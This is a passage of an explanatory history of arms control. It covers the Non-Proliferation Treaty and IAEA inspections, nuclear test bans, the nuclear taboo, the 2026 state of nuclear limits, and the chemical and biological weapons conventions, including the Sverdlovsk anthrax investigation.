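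The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

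The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, and much of their work resembles an audit. Each non-nuclear member declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors compare each plant's records with what they can count, weigh and sample. They also seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They aim to notice in time if roughly enough material for one bomb goes missing. The agency puts that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

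Unlike the Baruch Plan, the treaty leaves enrichment plants in national hands, so a country can legally build much of what it would need for a bomb and then withdraw. Auditing declared material also reveals little about what a country hides. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member in apparently good standing, had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. The IAEA then drew up a voluntary Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take swabs for traces of nuclear material.

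### Why three countries stopped

Sweden began studying atomic weapons in 1945, and in 1954 its supreme commander publicly recommended acquiring them. The governing Social Democrats split over the question, and the party's women's federation campaigned against the bomb. The government kept postponing a decision. Meanwhile, it allowed research that was officially for protection against nuclear attack, though much of it would also have helped to design a weapon. By the mid-1960s Sweden was probably within a few years of a bomb, but many officers had lost interest because it would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Sweden had in effect already decided against the bomb when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

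Sweden was neutral and had no American security guarantee, although its planners probably expected some American help in a war with the Soviet Union. The United States also sold Sweden reactor fuel on the condition that it be used only for peaceful purposes. This expectation and the fuel condition made it easier to decide against nuclear weapons, but Sweden did so mainly because opponents of the weapons gradually won a long domestic argument.

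Under American pressure, South Korea stopped trying to build nuclear weapons. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions there, and President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme soon afterwards. He arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials threatened to block the financing of a South Korean nuclear power station and warned that the security relationship was at risk. Park gave up the French plant in January 1976. South Korea had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, so joining the treaty had not been enough to stop him. The alliance both reassured Park and gave the United States leverage over him, because he needed American troops more than a bomb that might drive them away.

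The United States also forced Taiwan to stop suspicious nuclear work in the 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with information about the programme.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then gave them up. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in 1990, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. He told the public in 1993. He said the threat had receded because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Cold War was ending. Giving up the bombs was also likely to end South Africa's isolation. Many observers suspect that his government did not want to hand them to the African National Congress, which was likely to win a free election. Years of sanctions had not prevented the government from building the weapons. The treaty gave it a recognised way to show that it had destroyed them, since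 inspectors could compare its production records with the uranium that remained.

Montgomery considers South Africa the only country to have given up nuclear weapons it truly possessed. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned Soviet warheads in the 1990s, but Moscow had kept control of the launch codes.

### How much of this was American power

The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that the United States worked much harder to keep other countries from getting the bomb than most Cold War accounts suggest. It used guarantees, sanctions, treaties and threats on friends as well as enemies. On this view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly gave a respectable form to what the United States wanted. South Korea and Taiwan fit the argument well. The argument also implies that non-proliferation has depended on the United States' position in the world, and may weaken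 if that position does.

Sweden and South Africa fit much less well. American pressure also failed against Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea, which either depended less on the United States or had stronger reasons to want a bomb. The Soviet Union, too, helped to write the treaty, mainly because it wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the failures are easier to see than the successes. He found that sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way, but that once American law made them likely, countries that depended on the United States became reluctant to start one.

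Miller's finding gives power a large role, but the treaty still mattered. American officials could punish a secret programme only if they knew about it, and inspections helped them find out. A country that had signed the treaty also found it harder to claim that its bomb was nobody else's business. Park wanted a weapon that South Korea could probably have built, and the country still does not have one fifty years later. That counts against the claim that people use every powerful technology they can build, whether or not Park stopped willingly. His willingness matters more to anyone hoping to repeat the success, because few countries have ever had as much influence over others as the United States had over South Korea in 1975.

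### The test bans of 1963 and 1996

A nuclear explosion in the air, in space or under water produces fallout or other signs that foreign governments can detect from far away. An underground explosion mostly shakes the ground. In 1963 seismologists could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

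In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate, not a calculation of how many inspections would catch a cheat. Inspectors looking for signs of a test could also gather intelligence. The two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language too, so agreeing on five inspections might not have settled matters. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

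The Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Its signatories gave up the tests that were easiest to detect and moved their testing underground, which was a good substitute. Roughly three-quarters of the two thousand or so nuclear tests in history have taken place underground. France and China refused to sign, and France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

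Doubts about hidden tests then helped to delay a full ban for three decades. A government can weaken a test's seismic signal through decoupling, which means exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. Daley describes how each camp chose its assumptions about this technique. Opponents of a ban imagined ideal geology and competent cheats, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide all other evidence of the test. Meanwhile, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing detection methods that later went into the 1996 treaty.

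The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine have not, including China, Russia and the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Although the treaty is not in force, its monitoring network is operating, with about 300 stations that measure vibrations in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton.

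India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, and North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. No country that signed it is known for certain to have exploded a nuclear weapon since. This is a remarkable record for a treaty that has never been in force, but the United States, at least, gave up little. It carried out more than a thousand tests before stopping in 1992, and its laboratories now rely on computer models and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. China carried out only 45 tests. The experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would too, and would use the chance to catch up. A ban is much easier for a country to keep when it preserves that country's lead, so China's restraint is better evidence of willingness to accept a disadvantage,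 provided China has in fact kept to the ban.

At the 2026 review conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States accused China of conducting a prohibited nuclear test in 2020, while China said it had honoured its testing moratorium (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). President Trump had already ordered the Department of War in October 2025 to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements by senior officials did not make clear whether Trump meant explosive tests.

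A year later Trump's administration still had not said, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. The administration had set off a large blast about 300 metres under Nevada, but it used conventional explosives in a prepared cavity, to learn how to detect "decoupled" nuclear tests, which are muffled in this way. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment with the suspicion that China conducts such tests. In May 2026 the United States also joined Britain and France in endorsing better monitoring and a standard of zero yield, though its diplomats tried to remove support for the test-ban treaty from the conference's final document. As far as anyone had shown, the moratorium had survived Trump's order, but with less support from the United States, the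 country that gains most from it.

### Why nobody has used a bomb since Nagasaki

No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even in wars it was losing. The simplest explanation is fear of retaliation. This explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union held back after both had large arsenals, and it probably contributed to the care that India and Pakistan took to avoid escalation in May 2025.

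The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues that deterrence cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against enemies that had none, as in the Vietnam and Persian Gulf wars. She believes that a taboo against using them developed after 1945, partly through public protest and diplomacy. Some of her evidence comes from officials who disliked the taboo. In 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that it would somehow have to be destroyed, which suggests that it constrained them.

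A rival explanation for why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945 is that they would not have been much use. In the 1960s, a group of scientists advising the Pentagon studied nuclear strikes in Vietnam and found few suitable targets. They also warned that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained nuclear weapons from its allies and used them in response. During the Gulf crisis, Colin Powell, the senior American military officer, asked his staff what it would take to destroy an Iraqi division spread out in the desert. They concluded that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons, and Powell wrote in his memoirs that the result unnerved him.

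These explanations are hard to separate. A leader who thinks that using a bomb would disgrace the country has less reason to buy the small, accurate weapons that might make it useful, and the scientists' warning about Vietnam was partly an argument from deterrence. Archives can also mislead, because a leader who finds the idea unthinkable may never discuss it. But at times the taboo does seem to have had some effect of its own. In April 1972 Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that he would rather use the nuclear bomb in Vietnam than a milder option they were discussing. Kissinger said that would be too much, and the conversation moved on, though Nixon may only have been talking tough.

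If the taboo is strong, ordinary people should reject nuclear weapons even when they would work better than conventional ones. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) on a representative sample of American adults recruited by the polling company YouGov. Participants read a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with nuclear or conventional missiles, and both would kill about the same number of civilians. The researchers randomly varied how likely the conventional strike was to succeed.

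*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) made the choice resemble Truman's. In 2015, another representative YouGov sample of Americans read that Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and that the resulting war had reached a stalemate. The president could continue the ground invasion, which was expected to kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. The kind of bombing and the number of civilian deaths varied between groups of respondents.

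| Study | The choice participants read about | Preferred the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Press, Sagan and Valentino | Nuclear strike, 90% likely to work; conventional also 90% | 19% |
| Press, Sagan and Valentino | Nuclear strike, 90%; conventional 70% | 39% |
| Press, Sagan and Valentino | Nuclear strike, 90%; conventional 45% | 51% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians, or invasion | 56% |
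| Sagan and Valentino | Nuclear strike killing 2 million civilians, or invasion | 48% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Conventional bombing killing 100,000 civilians, or invasion | 67% |

When both missiles worked equally well, most people in the Syrian experiment chose the conventional one, but this aversion to nuclear weapons quickly gave way when the nuclear missile worked better. Press and his colleagues concluded that people were mainly weighing consequences, including the danger of setting a precedent, rather than obeying an absolute prohibition. In the Iranian scenario, changing from conventional to nuclear bombing with the same death toll reduced support by about twelve percentage points, which suggests that the public's specific dislike of nuclear weapons is rather small. Close to 60% said they would approve of a nuclear strike the president had already ordered, even with two million dead.

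These results weaken the idea that public outrage would stop a president from using nuclear weapons. They are less damaging to Tannenwald's argument about the people who make the decision. Presidents hear from allies, generals and lawyers and have to live with the result, while survey participants spend a few minutes on an invented war. But a taboo that holds mainly among officials could disappear faster than one that most voters share. Nobody has yet found a case in which leaders rejected a nuclear strike only because they thought it was wrong, when it would have been clearly useful and safe from retaliation.

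### The limits in late 2026

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of nuclear warheads fell 83%, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. Russia has about 5,420 of these, the United States 5,042 and China 620. Most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, as the Cold War ended. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads, and the number available to the world's armed forces has started to rise again.

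New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but both governments said they were keeping to the limits (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). Putin offered to keep to them for another year. Trump did not accept, because he wanted a treaty that included China, and China refuses to join while its arsenal is so much smaller. Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that nuclear war must never be fought. They announced no arms control negotiations (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

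The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but its members disagree about whether the nuclear powers are meeting their disarmament obligations. Their review conference ended on 22 May without a final document, as the previous two had. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the immediate obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on it, and Iran would not accept it in a text that no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The five recognised nuclear powers had also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

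The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites have also disrupted inspections. American and Israeli strikes hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan in June 2025, and the sites were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have since visited the Bushehr power station but not the bombed sites. The IAEA therefore does not know what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would not return to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions had been met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

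The agency now says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material, a point four Western governments stressed in a statement quoted in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. This is far from proof that Iran is building a bomb. In October the agency's director general said he had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants.

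Some Iranians want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, describes growing calls to reconsider membership, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader. *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*, by the Russian journalist Церковный (2026), reports that members of parliament had registered withdrawal bills by 23 November. Iran's complaint has some force, because two nuclear-armed states bombed sites that were under international safeguards. Its opponents answer that no civilian programme needs uranium enriched to 60%. Both arguments reflect a weakness in the treaty, which lets a country come close to a bomb legally and leaves other governments to decide how to respond.

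South Korea and Japan are debating nuclear weapons because they face a nuclear-armed North Korea and a growing Chinese arsenal, and are less sure than they used to be that the United States would fight for them. For several years, polls in South Korea have found that around 70% of the public favours building nuclear weapons. President Yoon Suk-yeol raised the possibility in January 2023, but that April he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in exchange for a larger say in American nuclear planning.

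Japan has promised since 1967 not to possess or make nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. Much of the debate there is about the last promise, which Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi questioned before she took office. Japan and South Korea both attended the 2026 review conference as non-nuclear members, and South Korea's delegate called for the complete denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula. President Park gave up South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in 1976 because he feared losing American troops. A threat to withdraw them would have less influence on a South Korean president who already doubted that they would stay.

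## Chemical and biological weapons: a ban with inspectors and a ban without

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, the treaties on chemical and biological weapons let no country keep any. A permanent body of inspectors checks compliance with the chemical ban, but the biological ban has no inspectors. Both bans grew out of a one-page agreement that diplomats signed in 1925, after armies had used poison gas on each other for much of the First World War.

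### Gas at The Hague and at Ypres

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No army yet had an effective weapon of this kind. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* applied only to wars between its parties, and stopped applying if a non-party joined the fighting. The United States never signed. The UK government (1907) joined eight years later, and left out the word "sole" when it quoted the declaration. Separate Hague rules on land warfare prohibited poison. According to the legal historian Miloš Vec, most lawyers before 1915 took this to mean such things as fouling wells.

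On 22 April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along six kilometres of front near the Belgian town of Ypres. The wind carried about 150 tonnes of gas towards Allied soldiers who had no masks, and part of the line collapsed. But the German chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, had intended the attack mainly as a diversion and had no reserves ready to exploit the collapse.

German officials and lawyers offered several excuses. The gas had come from cylinders, so it arguably fell outside a ban on projectiles. The *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915) reprinted a French War Ministry instruction from February on grenades and cartridges of irritant gas, and claimed that Germany had only followed France. The French army had fired tear gas since August 1914, but Germany had also fired irritant shells that October. After the war, German writers added that gas was not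 "poison" and caused no unnecessary suffering. Some argued that the real purpose of a gas shell was to disable the enemy, so spreading gas was not its "sole" object.

A reprisal is an unlawful act that the law excuses because the enemy broke the law first. As Vec points out, Germany therefore admitted that there was a rule against gas when it claimed to be answering French gas. The Allies made the same admission in 1918, when the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to both sides to give up gas and they replied that their own use was a reprisal. Historians disagree about whether Britain had formally protested in 1915, and nobody has found a protest from France, which was more interested in catching up with Germany's gas weapons.

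One German officer had predicted in his diary that the world would "rage about it first and then imitate us". Britain released chlorine at Loos that September, and over three days its own gas injured more than 2,600 British soldiers and killed seven. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* puts gas casualties, killed and wounded, at 186,000 for Britain, 130,000 for France, 107,000 for Germany and 73,000 for the United States. The total for these countries, the ones with dependable records, is 496,000. An often-repeated total of 1.3 million casualties, with about 90,000 deaths, depends heavily on an old estimate for Russia that historians dispute.

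Gas did not decide the First World War. Masks made it much less effective, and by January 1917 every British soldier had a respirator with a charcoal filter. Armies still fired more gas each year because it forced the enemy to fight in masks and made ground dangerous to cross. By the armistice, about half of all German artillery shells contained gas. So by the time diplomats tried to ban gas in the 1920s, generals considered it useful but had learned not to expect much from it.

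### A promise not to strike first

In 1920 the League of Nations asked its military advisers about gas. They called it cruel, but no more so than other common methods of warfare if armies used it only on combatants. They also thought that limits on peacetime production would not stop its use in war. The French delegate René Viviani thought its ingredients would make gas even harder to control than guns. Many of the chemicals that armies had used as weapons also had commercial uses. A treaty that five powers negotiated in Washington in 1922 would have banned gas, but France rejected it because of its rules on submarines.

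Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, traces how the surviving ban came out of a conference on the arms trade. The American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting gas for use in war. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them vulnerable to countries that could make their own. An Italian general, de Marinis, argued that a trade ban would achieve little unless states also renounced chemical warfare. The conference's lawyers could not agree that international law already prohibited it, so the delegates wrote a separate protocol on use and extended it to "bacteriological" weapons at Poland's request. The *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* (1925) describes gas as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world".

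The Geneva Protocol left governments free to make and store gas, and it had no inspectors. Its members also agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". Zanders compares this to a contract, which stops applying when one side breaks it. Many governments made this explicit when they ratified, reserving the right to ignore the protocol in a war with a country that had not joined, or whose forces or allies used gas first. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* concludes that this made the protocol a no-first-use agreement. Such a promise restricted an army little, since it could keep its stocks, continue its research and retaliate in kind.

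The protocol took effect in 1928. Italy had joined it but still used mustard gas in 1935 and 1936 in Ethiopia, which had also joined and had no gas to retaliate with.

### Why gas stayed in store in the Second World War

Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, but none of them used it as a regular weapon on European battlefields. Moral scruples do not explain Germany's restraint, since its leaders murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers.

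Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not have. In May 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist and director at IG Farben, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents as well. He was wrong, but Germany had good reason to worry about older gases, because by then Allied bombers could reach its cities much more easily than its own bombers could reach Britain. In July 1944 Churchill asked his staff for a cold-blooded study of a gas attack on Germany. They advised against using gas, partly because Germany would reply in kind.

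If fear of retaliation held armies back, we would expect them to have used gas on enemies who could not retaliate with it. The wars of the 1930s and 1940s mostly fit this pattern.

| Who might have used gas | Could the enemy reply with gas? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Italy used mustard gas |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | No | Japan used chemical weapons on up to 2,091 occasions |
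| Japan against the United States, 1941–45 | Japan's leaders thought so | A few small incidents |
| Germany against Britain and the United States | Yes | Germany did not use its stocks |
| United States against Japan, summer 1945 | Only weakly | The United States did not use gas |

Japan makes the best test because the same army faced two very different enemies. In *No Retaliation in Kind*, the historian Walter Grunden compares its conduct in China and the Pacific. Japanese troops in China mostly used tear gas and irritant smoke, but also mustard gas and other lethal agents. During a three-day battle at Ichang in October 1941, they fired gas shells for over four hours and dropped more than 300 gas bombs. An American officer who investigated counted 1,600 casualties, including 600 deaths. Estimates of total Chinese gas casualties range from about 37,000 to 80,000. In the Pacific, Grunden found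 only a few incidents, including two uses of toxic smoke on Guadalcanal in January 1943.

President Roosevelt warned Japan in June 1942 that if it went on using gas against China or any other ally, the United States would retaliate "in full measure". The threat was largely hollow at the time, because the Americans had too little gas in the Pacific. Hideki Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, told American interrogators in 1946 that he had opposed using gas because of American industrial power. He was about to stand trial, so his word alone would be weak evidence, but the army's conduct during the war supports it. In the summer of 1944, while Japan was losing, the army recalled its gas munitions to the rear so that no desperate unit could provoke the Americans by firing them. It is unlikely to have done this only to look good afterwards.

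The comparison is imperfect because conditions in China would have favoured using gas even if nobody had feared retaliation. Grunden notes that Japanese troops tended to use gas when attacking across open country, as in China, and that it suited them much less when defending small islands. Chinese soldiers also often lacked masks, so gas worked better on them.

Fear of retaliation also does not fully explain the restraint on gas, since Britain and Germany could retaliate against each other's bombing too, and both bombed cities anyway. In *Cooperation under Fire*, Jeffrey Legro (1995) compared gas with the bombing of cities and submarine attacks on merchant ships. Governments had hoped before the war to limit all three, but only the restraint on gas lasted. Legro attributes the difference to what each military service was used to doing. The British air force had organised itself around bombing,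 and German submariners around sinking ships, whereas most armies thought of gas as a nuisance that depended on the wind and slowed their advance. They neglected it in peacetime and so were never ready to gain much from it in war.

Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that armies were unprepared for gas warfare partly because of the norm against it. Soldiers had also disliked machine guns and submarines but had got used to them. Gas was different, in his account, because treaties and public revulsion had set it apart as an illegitimate kind of weapon, which made it harder for officers to get money for it and fit it into their plans.

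Britain's plans for 1940 show the limits of the norm against using gas. Its commanders prepared to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed, although Britain had promised not to use gas first. The American record is better evidence that the norm mattered. After heavy losses on the island of Tarawa in November 1943, the head of the US Chemical Warfare Service asked to use gas against Japanese positions. His superiors refused, largely because Germany might then use it in Europe. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that danger, but General George Marshall still failed to get approval for gas in the planned invasion of Japan. Grunden, drawing on the historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon, attributes this to Roosevelt's moral abhorrence of gas, which had shaped American policy, and to poor preparation. Roosevelt had died in April, and Japan surrendered before anyone had to decide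 whether to keep that policy during an invasion.

The threat of retaliation therefore explains best whom armies spared, since the countries that used gas in these years used it on people who could not retaliate. The norm against gas and the armies' lack of interest in it help explain why using it needed a special decision by top leaders when firebombing a city did not. Japan faced no legal penalty for using gas. Jeanne Guillemin, writing in the same volume as Grunden, describes how prosecutors at the Tokyo war crimes tribunal dropped China's charges under the influence of American military intelligence.

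### How inspectors check the chemical ban

States have used gas since then, but as SGR's *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban* notes, never on the scale of the First World War. The worst case was Iraq, which used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988. The Geneva Protocol gave the United Nations a legal basis to investigate, and UN experts confirmed that Iraq had used gas, but other governments did little in response. The war did persuade many of them that banning the use of chemical weapons was not enough if states could keep their stocks.

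The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons, even if an enemy uses them first. The ban also covers ordinary chemicals when they are meant for use as weapons, so a water company can keep chlorine to treat water, but an air force can't use it in an attack.

Each member begins by declaring its chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle certain listed chemicals. The lists rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Nerve agents have almost no civilian use, so the convention allows only tiny amounts for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but plastics manufacturers need it in large quantities, so they may make it but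 must report it.

The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. On a routine visit to a factory, they compare its declaration with its records and equipment, and they may take samples. They mainly check whether the factory does what its owner says and whether it is making anything it shouldn't. Unlike nuclear inspectors, they don't try to account for every kilogram of material.

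A member that suspects another of hiding something can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The accused government has no right to refuse. It can cover sensitive equipment and restrict where inspectors go, but it must try to address their concerns in some other way. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that demanded one and found nothing would look foolish, and might have to reveal its intelligence sources or face a challenge in return.

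Eight countries declared stocks of chemical weapons, which totalled 72,304 tonnes. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. Both were supposed to destroy their stocks by 2007 and missed even the extended deadline of 2012, mostly because safe destruction was slow, expensive and unpopular with people who lived nearby. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, which eliminated the last declared stock in the world. Inspectors watched the work at each stage. Japan is separately clearing the shells that its army left in China.

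### Syria, Russia and what inspectors could not stop

Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed about 90 people at Khan Shaykhun, and a joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

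The convention's members got around the veto in 2018 by voting to let the OPCW name those responsible. Its investigators have since attributed several attacks to Bashar al-Assad's forces, including a chlorine attack that killed 43 people at Douma in 2018. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote. None of this forced Assad to give up what he had hidden. Inspectors gained much better access after rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and in 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might need to be checked.

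It is harder to settle whether Russia has broken the ban. OPCW laboratories confirmed that the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018 with a Novichok, a nerve agent from a family that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. They found a related substance in samples from the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Britain and other governments blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and had already destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. In 2024 the United States also accused Russian troops in Ukraine of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The OPCW has found tear gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches. The convention lets police use tear gas but bans its use as a weapon of war.

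Nearly every country belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have done neither. The declared stocks are gone, so the arguments in 2026 are about undeclared weapons, which routine inspections are worst at finding.

### The biological ban and the programme it did not stop

Japan also used biological weapons in China. From early 1941 the Chinese government accused it of spreading plague in several cities and killing hundreds of people. American officials later gave the Japanese scientists responsible immunity from prosecution in return for their data.

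The United States had biological weapons by the 1960s and had tested them over the Pacific. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. His advisers had concluded that the weapons added little to a country with nuclear weapons, because they acted slowly and unpredictably. The advisers also feared, as Joy later wrote, that other countries could easily copy them. Protests over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had made the whole subject embarrassing.

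The Biological Weapons Convention, which followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Members may keep germs and toxins only for peaceful or protective purposes, in amounts those purposes justify. The treaty does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union would not accept them, and Western governments did not insist, partly because they thought the weapons had little military value. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

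The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation and did produce some medicines and vaccines, but much of its work was on weapons. Ken Alibek, its deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and said it had employed more than 30,000 people. He and others have said that Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating and saw Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons as a trick. Sakharov said Stalin would have interpreted an American pause on the hydrogen bomb in much the same way.

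Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but did not know how large it was. They learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. By then the programme had been running for about fifteen years in violation of a treaty.

### What happened at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union had come close to exposure ten years earlier. In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, a city with a military biology laboratory known as Compound 19. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at the laboratory but could not inspect it.

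The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had argued for Nixon's renunciation, had thought the Soviet account plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden notes and tissue samples from the autopsies. These indicated that the victims had inhaled anthrax rather than eaten it.

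Guillemin, a member of the team, interviewed survivors and the families of the dead to find out where each person had been during the day in early April. When the team marked these places on a map, most fell in a narrow strip that began at Compound 19 and ran about four kilometres south to the edge of the city. Several victims lived elsewhere and had entered the strip only for army reserve classes that began on Monday 2 April. Sheep and cattle died in villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind blew in that direction on 2 April, but not on the other days when the reservists could have been exposed.

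*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published by Meselson and his colleagues in 1994, concluded that anthrax had escaped from the laboratory into the air that Monday. Contaminated meat could not easily explain why the victims were along the wind's path. The study does not show what the laboratory was making or what went wrong there, but President Boris Yeltsin had said in 1992 that the military was responsible. The proof came fifteen years after the deaths, and only because the Soviet government, which had hidden the evidence, no longer existed.

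### The protocol that failed

Members of the convention began negotiating an inspection system in 1995. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random and investigated suspicious outbreaks.

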